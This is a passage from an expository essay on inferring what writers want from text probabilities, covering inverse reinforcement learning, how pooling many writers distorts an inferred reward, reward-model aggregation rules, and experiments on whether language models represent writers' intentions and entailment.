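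Systematic mistakes are harder to correct for. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated agents with various known biases, in random decision problems and in a driving task, and tried to infer their rewards. When the inference program was given the agent's bias, the bias sometimes hindered the inference and sometimes helped it. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality did far more damage than the biases themselves. One simulated agent could see only a few steps ahead and went to a nearby reward, missing a better one further off. An observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality would conclude that the nearby reward was almost as good. A writer who plans only a few words ahead could likewise start sentences well and finish them clumsily, leading a model to infer that the clumsy endings were acceptable to her.

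### Separating what people want from how they pursue it

Knowing the bias solves much of the problem in those simulations. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider the case where nobody knows the bias. They model a person as a reward and a *planner*, a rule that takes in a reward and produces behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and habits. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward and the planner from it.

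To remove any worry about lack of data, they let the observer know exactly what the person would do in every situation. Even then, any reward at all is compatible with her behaviour, because some planner turns that reward into what she does. Three explanations always work in addition to the true one:

- She wants nothing, and her planner ignores rewards and produces her behaviour out of pure habit.
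- She wants to do exactly what she does, with a reward of 1 for each action she takes and 0 for any other, and her planner picks the highest reward.
- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and her planner picks the lowest reward.

Reversing the sign works for the true explanation as well. If a rational planner pursuing R produces her behaviour, so does an anti-rational planner that is given −R and chooses whatever scores worst. In the maximum-entropy formula, the anti-rational planner has a negative temperature, since −R at a temperature of −1 gives the same probabilities as R at 1. Only the assumption that temperatures are positive determines the direction of the preference.

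Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation that fits does not rule out pure habit or perfect perversity. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits must reproduce the person's behaviour, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The habit explanation needs only that program plus a line or two to set the rewards to zero and make the planner ignore them, so it is about as short as any explanation can be. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward in the true explanation also adds almost nothing to its length, so what the person wants and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

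Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with qualitative support, that the true explanation is longer than the silly ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods. The effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a faithful account of the buyers would have to include details like that. The result about reversed signs is more secure, since it needs only a programming language in which a minus sign adds little code. Designing a language that gives the true explanation the shortest code would require knowing that explanation first. A preference for simplicity still fails to identify the true explanation when it counts a program's running time as well as its length.

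The endogenous reward closely resembles the second explanation in the list, since it favours whatever the writer does most. If she is noisily rational in the maximum-entropy sense, this reward is correct up to shaping and scale. But we can't use her text to test that assumption, as we saw with the loaded die.

### House style and habitual errors

Suppose a newspaper prints "per cent" as two words, and one of its reporters has written it that way four hundred times. She may like it, or she may type it out of habit and have no view. She may find it fussy but want to avoid an argument with the copy desk, in which case she is acting rationally on a preference about the copy desk. In principle, she may hate it and always choose what she hates. The four hundred examples fit this last possibility as well as the others, and readers dismiss it because of what they know about people. A reward inferred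 from her articles favours "per cent" in all four cases.

Under the maximum-entropy assumption, a writer's rare errors count as noise, but her habitual errors look like preferences. Suppose the temperature is 1. If someone types "teh" once for every 999 times she types "the", the inferred reward is still 6.9 points higher for "the". If another writer puts "could of" for "could have" 95 times in 100, the inferred reward is 2.9 points higher for "could of", although she might be embarrassed to see it in print. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that repeated mistakes distort an inference that assumes noisy rationality.

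A writer who types "could of" can be described as wanting standard English but having a faulty habit, or as wanting to write "could of" and doing so efficiently. Most readers would immediately choose the faulty habit, and most would be right, but they would be relying on a belief about what writers generally want.

### What could narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people want or what counts as rational that observation alone cannot supply. They do not conclude that wishes are unknowable. People judge each other's preferences and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so they must share some such assumptions. The hope is that a few of these assumptions, together with data, will be enough to infer what people want.

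We might reasonably assume that writers want standard spelling and grammar unless something suggests otherwise, and so attribute "could of" to habit. But a novelist may give the phrase to a character on purpose, so the assumption has to take account of the type of text. People also disagree to some extent about what to assume. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

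Asking the writer what she intended would help, and so would watching her revise. If she changes "could of" to "could have", she probably wanted the second version. This is still an assumption, because a house style might have prompted the change, but it seems much safer than assuming that people want whatever they write most often. Her answers should also be treated with some caution, since what people say about their values can change with the order of the questions.

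Richer data can remove some of the other ambiguity. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that a maximum-entropy demonstrator's reward can be determined up to a constant by observing the demonstrator pursue it under two different discounts or in sufficiently different environments. An ordinary corpus is poorly suited to this because, in the formal picture, every text has the same rule for what follows a token. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons can also determine the rewards of single steps, if people compare fragments of every length, including a single step against nothing, and their mistakes follow the assumed pattern exactly.

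Neither approach solves the whole problem. Multiplying both the reward and the temperature by ten leaves maximum-entropy behaviour unchanged in every environment, so observing more environments does not show how strong a preference is. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also leaves behaviour unchanged everywhere.

Evidence about a person's internal reasoning could separate rewards that fit the same behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls a confident bet from Bob. If she wants money, she may have looked at her cards and decided that she would probably win. If she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, she may have looked at his confidence and decided that she would probably lose. These opposite rewards lead to the same call through different reasoning, so someone who could inspect that reasoning could tell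 which reward she had. They would first have to know which part of her thinking represented the cards and which represented Bob's confidence.

A corpus contains no record of its writers' thinking. Researchers can inspect a language model's internal workings, but these show how the model predicts the writers' words, which may be quite unlike how the writers chose them.

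## What reward results when many writers are pooled

Even if every writer in a corpus chose words exactly as the maximum-entropy assumption describes, and there were no ambiguity about any one writer's reward, next-token training would still learn a single set of probabilities from all of them. The endogenous reward would then be a pooled reward for people who may want different things. Li and colleagues prove their theorems for a single expert, so the theorems don't establish how the pooled reward relates to each writer's reward. That relationship can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

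### From many rewards to one

Let k stand for a writer, x for a prompt and y for a response. Writer k's return for y is R_k(y), and her soft value for the prompt is V_k(x). As in the single-writer case, she writes y with probability exp((R_k(y) − V_k(x))/α). Let p(k|x) be her share of all the texts in the corpus that begin with x. To find how often y follows x in the whole corpus, multiply each writer's probability of writing y by her share and add up the results. A model that has learned the corpus perfectly gives y this probability. The endogenous return is α times its logarithm, apart from a constant that is the same for every response to x:

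pooled return of y = α log Σ p(k|x) exp((R_k(y) − V_k(x))/α)

The sum runs over the writers, and the formula follows directly from the definitions. (It assumes that all writers have the same temperature. If they don't, each writer's own temperature goes inside the exponential.)

Subtracting the soft value V_k(x) makes each writer's probabilities add up to one. Adding 100 to all of a writer's returns also adds 100 to her soft value, so someone who likes every possible answer gets no more influence than someone who dislikes them all. A writer's total influence on a prompt is fixed by p(k|x), her share of the text written for it.

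*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates a general lemma by which a pool of such writers, like the loaded die, is optimal for some reward. A close fit between the pooled reward and the corpus is therefore no evidence that the writers agreed.

### Cyclists and shopkeepers

Suppose a town council asks for letters about its high street, and every letter gives one of three answers: close the street to cars (A), close it at weekends (B), or leave it open (C). Cyclists write 60% of the letters and shopkeepers write 40%. The table shows each group's probabilities, the pool's probabilities, and two ways of scoring the answers, with the temperature set to 1.

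| Answer | Cyclists | Shopkeepers | Pooled text | Pooled reward | Average of the two groups' rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: close it | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.424 | −0.86 | −2.06 |
| B: weekends only | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.290 | −1.24 | −1.24 |
| C: leave it open | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.286 | −1.25 | −2.91 |

The pooled reward is the logarithm of the pooled probability, and it ranks A first. The last column is the average of the two groups' separate log probabilities, with weights of 60% and 40%. This average ranks B first because each group finds B tolerable and the other group's favourite very bad. If the shopkeepers wrote 60% of the letters instead, the pooled reward would rank C first.

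B never ranks first in the pooled reward, whatever the mix of these two groups. Its probability is always 0.29, while either A or C always has at least 0.355. But B has the highest average whenever the cyclists' share is between about 21% and 79%.

The two scores differ because the pooled formula adds probabilities before taking the logarithm, and a sum depends mostly on its largest terms. The cyclists supply 0.420 of A's pooled probability of 0.424. An answer can therefore score well if one large group often writes it, even if everybody else would hate it. If the shopkeepers became so opposed to closing the street that they never wrote A, its pooled probability would fall only to 0.420.

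### Volume and strength of feeling

The shares in the formula are shares of texts, so a group that wrote 60% of the letters may not make up 60% of the people. Ten cyclists who send three letters each and twenty shopkeepers who send one each would produce the 60–40 split in the table. Counting each person once would give the shopkeepers two thirds of the weight, and C would have the highest probability, at 0.47. Residents who send no letters have no weight under either method.

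Strength of feeling has a limited effect on the pooled probabilities. If the shopkeepers cared six times as strongly about the street as the table implies, but chose their words at the same temperature, the averaged reward would rank C first. They would write C in almost every letter, raising its pooled probability to 0.404, but A would remain first at 0.42. Even if they cared a million times as strongly, C would reach only 0.406, which is all of the shopkeepers' letters plus the few from cyclists who would leave the street open. If the shopkeepers' temperature rose in proportion to their feelings, their letters would not change.

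Averaging the groups' rewards may not give a better answer than pooling them. It assumes that the rewards share a common scale, which cannot be determined from the letters, and that probability depends exponentially on reward. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes an older observation by Caragiannis and Procaccia about a simpler model, in which each person votes for one option with probability equal to its utility for them. In that model, the vote totals estimate total utility without bias. If residents wrote letters this way, A's average utility would be 0.424 and B's 0.290, so the most common answer would also be the best on average. The same letters therefore support closing the street under one account of how people write and a weekend compromise under the other.

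In real text, the same opinion can also be worded in many ways. If cyclists split evenly between "close the street" and "shut it to cars", each wording has a pooled probability of about 0.21, and a compromise with a single stock wording at 0.29 now gets the highest reward. One could add up the probabilities of all the wordings of an opinion, but someone would have to decide which wordings express it.

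### When pooling does no harm

If all writers have the same reward and temperature, every term in the sum is the same, and the formula reduces to R(y) − V(x), regardless of how much each of them writes. If they share a reward but some choose more carefully than others, the pooled reward still ranks the responses to a prompt correctly, because every writer produces the better response more often. The gaps between its scores may be wrong, though.

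Pooling also preserves any preference that everyone shares. Cyclists and shopkeepers who agree on nothing else may all prefer a letter that names the right street, and the pooled reward will then favor such a letter. These shared preferences probably include much of spelling, grammar and elementary fact, which may help explain how a reward inferred from millions of people could be useful at all.

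A prompt that identifies the writer also solves the problem. After "As a shopkeeper on this street, I think we should", nearly all the continuations come from shopkeepers, so p(k|x) for shopkeepers is close to 1 and the formula returns their reward. In a long text, the earlier part can also indicate who the writer is. Once a letter has complained about delivery vans, a well-trained model will predict the rest mostly from what shopkeepers write, so later tokens tend to reflect a narrower group than the first few.

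Some writers try to prevent this. The staff in the skincare case were allegedly told to invent personas, and a persona works only if the review looks like a customer's. A model reading such a page can't confidently tell which group wrote it, so its reward for the next sentence mixes what staff would write with what customers would write, weighted by how much each group posts.

### Many poor demonstrators and a few good ones

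Writers can also share a goal but differ in how well they pursue it. This case is easier because there is a true reward to find, but the reward inferred from their pooled text can still be wrong.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) observe in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that methods which maximise the likelihood of the data tend to give higher rewards to frequent actions, whether or not those actions are good. In their alternative, someone declares, for each demonstrator, an upper bound on how far that person's behaviour falls short of the best possible, rather than modelling how demonstrators choose. The method then keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator's shortfall is within the declared bound. The researchers call these rewards the *feasible reward set*.

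Their Proposition 3.9 shows that the usual methods can do badly by comparison. The proof for maximum-entropy inference uses two actions, one right and one wrong. A single good demonstrator nearly always takes the right one, and several bad demonstrators always take the wrong one. The maximum-entropy method fits one reward to everyone's behavior, with each demonstrator's noise level fixed in advance. With enough bad demonstrators, the inferred reward is higher for the wrong action.

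If every demonstrator has the noise level that Kim and colleagues use in their experiments, three bad demonstrators and one good one are enough to make the recovered reward favour the wrong action by at least 0.9 out of a possible 1. If somebody instead declares that the good demonstrator falls short by at most 1%, the feasible set excludes every reward that favours the wrong action by more than about 0.01. The declared bound for the bad demonstrators is 100%, which doesn't exclude any rewards.

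The second half of the proposition extends this result to methods that learn from rankings of demonstrators. Kim and colleagues construct a three-action case in which every ranking given to the method is correct, yet the best-fitting reward gives the best action a score of zero.

They then tested the idea on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, using arithmetic questions that need a chain of one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "power". Each of five artificial demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the other four. When all five are pooled, a step that calls for addition is therefore marked "unknown" four times as often as "add". The researchers measured how often the learned score was higher for a fully correct answer than for one with a single wrong tool name.

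The maximum-entropy method managed this in only 32.3% of cases on average, below the reported 50% for a score that treats all answers alike. The feasible-set method averaged 70.2%, rising from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with all five. In a separate test on a grid with 20 shortcuts, each demonstrator knew one shortcut. Going from one demonstrator to twenty reduced the maximum-entropy method's shortfall only from 0.564 to 0.550, but reduced the feasible-set method's from 0.389 to 0.043.

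I would read the language-model result with some caution, because the feasible-set method was trained with deliberately bad answers that the maximum-entropy method didn't have. Each question had one such answer, with "unknown" at every step, and training rewarded the model for scoring the demonstrators' answers above it. The feasible-set method was also well ahead with a single demonstrator, when there was nothing to pool, so some of its advantage must come from something other than pooling. The proposition is better supported because it doesn't depend on an experiment.

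Applying the method to a corpus would require a bound for each writer, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these bounds may be unknown in practice. They suggest treating them as settings to tune. But tuning requires a test of success, and letters about a high street have no fully correct answer to test against. If one resident always writes A, another always writes C, and both are assumed to be perfect, the only rewards left give A and C the same top score, which reflects the disagreement but does little to settle it.

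### Pooled comparisons

Ordinary reward model training also pools people, since it fits one score to comparisons by many annotators, but it combines their preferences by a different rule.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the fitted reward ranks responses by their *Borda count*, which here means the average probability that people prefer a response to the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for each rival ranked below them. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model flexible enough to fit any set of scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a review, traces the underlying identity to the mathematician Zermelo.

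The high street example shows how much the rule matters. Suppose the residents compare pairs of answers, and each group's choices follow the usual formula with the rewards in the table. Then B wins 63% of its comparisons, A wins 52% and C wins 35%, so a reward model trained on these comparisons would rank the compromise first. Between A and B alone, residents would choose B 56% of the time. The pooled text implies that the same residents, with the same wishes, would choose A 59% of the time, so the difference comes only from the kind of data.

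Comparisons favour B here partly because they are noisy. A shopkeeper picks B over A 97% of the time and C over B only 71% of the time, and these percentages partly reflect how much each choice matters to her. If everyone always picked the answer they preferred, that information would be lost and A would come first, winning 60% of its comparisons while B won 50%.

Pooled comparisons can favour a majority over people with more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-advice chatbot whose customers are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This is a small gain for the majority and a serious loss for the students who need the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward ranks options by average utility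 if people's departures from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every option. But no method can always recover that ranking from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

Gölz and colleagues describe the fitted reward as belonging to a "mythical user", and calculate how badly real users could fare if a developer served that user. Suppose each person makes one comparison, and would pick an option worth 1 to them over an option worth 0 more than 99% of the time. Their lower bound then implies that no method of combining the comparisons can guarantee more than about 40% of the best possible average utility. This limit comes from specially constructed populations, and results for real ones may be much better.

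Near-duplicates affect the two kinds of pooling in opposite ways. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that adding similar options can change the winner under the Borda rule. In the noiseless version of the high-street vote, suppose a slightly clumsier wording of the weekend plan is added and everyone ranks it just below the original, B. B beats the new wording every time, so its share of wins rises to 67%, ahead of A's, although 60% of residents still prefer A to either version. In pooled text, a second wording would take probability from the first and lower B's reward.

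How people collect the comparisons can also matter. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a result by Xiao and others that, if a single evaluator labels each comparison, preference training respects majorities and ranks first any option that beats every other by majority vote. The Borda result concerns average choice probabilities, so the two results describe different data.

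Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured how pooling affects a real reward model. They used a public dataset in which half the comparisons came from people judging which response was more helpful, and half from people judging which was less harmful. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then tested the models on *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

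| Comparisons used for training | Harmful answer scored above safe one | Agreement with people's choices on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model favoured the harmful answer about seven times as often as the model trained on harmlessness alone did. Its performance on helpfulness was still decent, so anyone who checked only that could have missed the problem.

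They propose predicting a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that the comparisons came from people applying different standards, and the method finds such cases without labels for who applied which standard. Judging each response by the low end of its range cut the rate for one version of the method from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of agreement on helpfulness. A developer who replaced human comparisons with the endogenous reward would still be pooling people, giving more weight to those who write more, and would need another way to detect their disagreements.

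### Modelling the writers separately

Several methods try to recover the information lost in pooling by giving each source its own parameters. They differ in what the researcher must know to use them.

The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) needs to know the source of each demonstration but not its quality. The paper warns that standard methods applied to mixed data produce an averaged policy, which performs poorly if many of the demonstrations are poor. Its model assumes one true reward, and each source pursues a version of it with its own bias and precision. The method estimates the reward, biases and precisions together, and it gives more weight to precise sources when estimating the true reward.

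This suits a group of robot operators with different levels of skill but is less convincing for writers. Staff who follow a list of points to cover may produce very consistent reviews, and the model could treat their consistency as expertise. The split between the true reward and the biases is also ambiguous, because adding something to the shared reward and subtracting it from everyone's bias leaves every source's behaviour the same. In the high street example, the letters would fit equally well if the cyclists had the true reward and the shopkeepers were biased, or the reverse. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove only that the true reward is among the best-fitting ones.

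Differences between sources can even help a researcher infer the reward, but pooling the sources first loses that information. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, study experts who share a reward but plan different distances ahead. A researcher who assumes the wrong distances can infer a false reward that still reproduces every expert's behaviour. But in the paper's experiments with more than two experts, only a small set of distances could explain all the behaviour at once, which greatly narrowed the range of possible false rewards.

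Researchers have developed *multi-intention* inverse reinforcement learning for unlabelled demonstrations. *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* (2017) traces the approach to a 2011 method by Babes and others, which sorts demonstrations into clusters and infers a reward for each. The approach typically uses *expectation-maximisation*, which alternates between two steps. First, the program uses its current guess at the rewards to estimate how likely each one is to have produced each demonstration. Then it refits the rewards, using those estimates as weights. With the true rewards for the high street, the first step would give a 99% chance that a letter saying A came from a cyclist. For a letter saying B, the estimate would be only 60%, which is no better than guessing from the cyclists' share of the letters.

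*Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats the data as a mixture of maximum-entropy demonstrators, as the pooled formula does, and also estimates the number of intentions. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) uses a fixed number of possible rewards. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) groups demonstrators by their preferences and infers a set of constraints that they all respect, which seems a natural way to describe people who want different things but follow the same rules. It tests this in a simulated grid, which is very different from a web corpus.

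All of these methods need demonstrations with enough structure to tell the groups apart, and short texts by unknown writers may not have it. The 42.4%, 29.0% and 28.6% in the pooled letters could come equally well from the cyclists and shopkeepers described above, from three groups that each have one fixed answer, or from a single group of undecided people. More letters of the same kind would not help. Comparisons have a similar limit. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that choices between two responses cannot identify the mix of preferences among annotators who disagree, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

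Several letters from the same person would help, if the corpus recorded that they had the same author. Someone who wrote A in March, June and September is probably not undecided. Long letters may help too, because a writer's remarks about parking or delivery vans give clues to what she thinks about the street. A next-token model can use these clues to predict her next sentence. But no clues come before her first sentence, so the pooled reward for that sentence still combines everyone who might have written it.

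## Whether text probabilities reveal what writers were trying to say

When a model uses a shopkeeper's complaint about delivery vans to predict her next sentence, it draws on evidence about what she wants. Researchers disagree about how much a model can infer about writers' intentions from text alone.

### The argument that text is not enough

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intentions people use them to convey. On this definition, understanding a sentence means working out the intention from the words. Intentions concern things outside language, such as a window that someone wants open, but a corpus contains only words. So they argue that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn the relation, however much text it sees.

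In their best-known illustration, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting how the second person answers the first. Then he cuts the cable and takes the second person's place. He handles small talk well, and when the first islander sends plans for a coconut catapult, he can reply "Cool idea, great job!" without being detected, because the other islander often said that. But when a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, he can't give a useful answer, because he has never connected the words "stick" or "bear" with anything in the world.

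A current chatbot would probably handle the bear example better, but this doesn't settle the argument, because developers no longer train the most capable models on text alone. Cheng and Cotterell (2026) point out in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* that human preference judgements add a signal about successful communication that raw text lacks.

Bender and Koller concede that a collection of computer code may include tests that pair inputs with correct outputs, which would give a learner partial access to what the code does if it could recognise them as tests. They also accept that whatever the octopus learns reflects the islanders' intentions. A reward inferred from text might only need to reflect the writers' intentions well.

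Cheng and Cotterell calculate a limit on how good it can be. Let M be what a speaker means, U the words and C the context. The uncertainty about the meaning that remains once a listener has the words is

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain even for someone who knew the whole situation. The second is the uncertainty that knowing the situation would remove. In an example borrowed from Wittgenstein, a builder shouts "Slab!" and his workmates know that he wants them to bring one.

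They prove that when the set of possible meanings is finite, this remaining uncertainty limits how often any method can recover the right one. If every sentence left three meanings equally likely, the best possible success rate would be one third. A larger model or more training text could not raise that rate, because the limit comes from how people use the language.

Suppose that sincere customers wrote 90% of the reviews with a certain wording and paid staff wrote the rest. Someone who sees only the wording can do no better than to call all of these reviews sincere and be right 90% of the time. The reviewer's other posts might help. Cheng and Cotterell count earlier conversation as context, so the limit on accuracy is higher for a model that reads a long thread than for one that reads a single sentence. The theorem also concerns only what one speaker meant on one occasion, so a model could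 still learn a good deal about what people usually mean.

### Predicting text by inferring its writer

Andreas, whose scheme of beliefs, desires and intentions appeared earlier, argues that next-token prediction rewards this kind of learning. The web is full of contradictions, but most single documents come from one person with one set of beliefs and some aim in writing. To continue the text "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that" well, a predictor needs some idea of what else a person who believes this would believe, and knowing that rutabagas are not sentient is little help.

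Andreas claims that language models sometimes form partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the text so far, and that these representations affect what the models generate. He demonstrated both claims with a toy encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Each article listed ten statements chosen at random from those its author believed. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles without labeling them by author.

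A simple classifier identified the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. This is about the highest accuracy possible. If the two sets are the same size and don't overlap, and each token is one statement, an author who believes everything has a 1 in 16 chance of opening with five statements from the same set. Such an opening looks the same as one by an author who believes only that set, which limits accuracy to about 97.9%. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state for the first type of author, 89% of the articles it generated fitted that type.

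Real writers are harder to sort, and Andreas relies on earlier experiments by others for evidence about them. In 2017, Radford and others trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable, and predicted ratings, reduced to good or bad, with 92% accuracy. Forcing the unit to a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. Andreas treats the unit as a representation of what reviewers intended to express, but it represents the attitude expressed in the review. A paid five-star review of an acne mask would presumably raise the unit's value as much as a sincere one.

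The other experiment, published by Lin and others in 2022, used questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, a language model answered about 38% of them truthfully. When the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had thought carefully, it answered 58% truthfully. With a prompt full of conspiracy theories, it answered fewer than 20% truthfully. None of the prompts contained the answers, so the model must have had information about some true answers that it did not use with the ordinary prompt.

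Both experiments are old for this field. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tested newer but still small models, and measured separately whether they represent a person's aim and whether they act on it. In Kwon's messages, someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse. The opening remark shows whether they want it admired or criticised, and the rest of the message is the same in both versions. Kwon trained a simple classifier on the models' internal states and tested it on opening remarks worded in ways it had not seen.

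In two base models, the classifier identified the aim 99% of the time. A classifier that saw only which words were present did no better than chance. Kwon also tried messages that only implied the aim, such as by mentioning that the object was a birthday present for the sender's mother or was going into a portfolio. On these messages, accuracy was 87% to 95% across six models tuned for chat, but the word-only classifier reached 65%, so the result is a bit weaker than it looks.

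The models did less well in their replies. When the sender wanted admiration, three of the six chat models withheld unrequested feedback only 57% to 65% of the time, while the other three did so 82% to 93% of the time. Kwon then shifted the internal states of the first three along a direction related to the sender's aim, which raised their rates to between 85% and 98%. So these models contained information about the sender's aim that could guide their replies but often didn't by default.

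Kwon wrote the aims into the messages, so the experiment provides little evidence about cases where the wording leaves the aim unclear. The replies also came from chat models, whose later training may have taught them to offer feedback. The base-model result is more relevant to rewards inferred from a corpus, but it concerns only what the models represent.

### A writer's purpose as a formula

The experiments so far looked for traces of intention in trained models. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) instead assumed a purpose, wrote it as a formula, and worked out how it would affect the probabilities of texts. This is the closest linguists have come to treating writers' purposes as a reward and decoding something from the resulting probabilities.

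Their starting point is the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which cooperative speakers tell their listeners enough without telling them too much. Merrill and colleagues define a *Gricean speaker* as someone with beliefs w who produces a text z with probability proportional to

exp(α × information(z; w) − cost(z))

This has the same form as the maximum-entropy assumption. The return of a text is the information it conveys, weighted by α, minus the effort of producing it, which can be measured by its length, and the temperature is 1. Information measures how far the text moves an imagined reader towards the writer's picture of the world. If the reader gave that picture a 10% chance before reading and an 80% chance afterwards, the text conveyed log(80/10), or about 2.1 units. This reader takes in everything the first time, so repeating something conveys nothing more.

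Merrill and colleagues wanted to recover *entailment*. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, as "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". After writing "I have two cats", a Gricean speaker would hardly ever add "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, and would seldom add "I have a cat", because the reader already knows that. "One is orange" is a good continuation.

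Their Theorem 2 turns this into a test that uses only probabilities. Let x be the first sentence, y the second, and $ the end of the text. The test calculates

log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$)

and the theorem states that x entails y exactly when the result is zero.

To see why, let x be "I have two cats" and y be "I have a cat". The first two terms compare how often a writer who has written x adds y with how often she stops. Neither choice tells the reader anything new, so only the costs matter. If y costs 3 and stopping costs 1, she is e^(1−3), or 0.14, times as likely to add y as to stop, and the first two terms come to −2. The last two terms make the same comparison for a writer who has just written y and might repeat it. Repeating y wouldn't tell the reader anything new either, so this comparison also comes to −2. Subtracting one comparison from the other gives zero.

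Now let y be "One is orange", with the same cost, and suppose it adds information worth 4 once α is included. The first comparison becomes +2. Repeating "One is orange" still adds no information, so the second comparison remains −2, and the test gives 4.

The proof allows writers to have different beliefs. The theorem still holds for a corpus that mixes all their texts, as long as every writer has the purpose in the formula. This is an unusually benign case of pooling because the writers share a purpose even when they disagree about the facts.

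The theorem assumes perfect knowledge of the probabilities. Estimating them by counting would take about 10¹⁰ sentences for pairs of four-word sentences, roughly the size of the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and about 10¹⁷ for pairs of ten-word sentences. A language model can estimate the probability of a sentence it has never seen, but Merrill and colleagues doubted that real models would do this well enough. The test needs the probability that someone writes the same sentence twice in a row, which happens so rarely that training does little to make the estimate accurate. The method did separate entailed pairs from others when they tried it on simulated Gricean speakers with a language of seven utterances.

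They also prove a more general result. Suppose that whenever two accounts of what sentences mean disagree about entailment, they give some text different probabilities. Then some test based on probabilities will recover entailment, although they don't show what the test is. The proof also assumes we know how writers turn meanings into text. If we don't, the problem starts to resemble Armstrong and Mindermann's, in which an observer has to infer both what a person wants and how she pursues it.

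### The test gives the wrong sign

Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real language models. They used the smallest and largest public versions of six model families, from GPT-2 to Llama-2 and its chat version. They took sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment from four large datasets, and generated five smaller sets, each for one kind of entailment, such as the step from "all of the crops failed" to "some of the crops failed".

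They scored the test by how often it ranked a randomly chosen entailed pair above a randomly chosen pair without entailment, so a score of 50% is no better than guessing. On all four large datasets, the test scored clearly above 50% and higher than a baseline that used only sentence length.

But it did so only after the researchers reversed it. Under the theory, entailed pairs should score near zero and acceptable new information should score higher. Instead, entailed pairs tended to score higher than the rest, so a redundant second sentence was more likely than expected. The results were broadly similar when the researchers left out contradictions, which should score low anyway.

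The reversed test worked on more than one model, and models that predicted ordinary text better tended to do better on it. During Pythia-12b's training, its performance on three of the large datasets rose sharply after about a billion tokens. The researchers also fitted a small statistical model using only the four log-probabilities and the correct labels. On the large datasets, it gave the first two terms the opposite signs from those in the theorem. On the smaller datasets, the reversed test worked for "all" and "some", but the original direction worked better for "and" and "or", and in most cases for numbers.

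One possible problem was the assumption that writers avoid redundancy. To check it, Merrill and colleagues searched runs of six sentences from several kinds of text for cases where the first five entailed the sixth. They kept only the cases that two automatic classifiers agreed on, then removed mistakes by hand.

| Source | Sentences entailed by the five before them |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.24% |
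| Books | 0.27% |
| Reuters news | 0.38% |
| Yelp reviews | 0.50% |
| Yahoo! Answers | 0.82% |
| Multi-News | 1.88% |

These percentages are small, but the theory predicts far smaller ones. If a writer could always have used a sentence of the same length conveying 10 units of information, she should choose the redundant one at most e^(−10) of the time. That is about 0.005%, which the paper rounds to 0.001%. Real writers were redundant at least 50 times as often as the theory allows.

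About 44% of the redundant sentences were repetitions, and another 36% were summaries or conclusions. In one Yelp review, an annoyed customer says his beer came with a lemon in it, then adds that it was not an orange. Another review describes watery oysters for several sentences and ends by calling them fairly disappointing.

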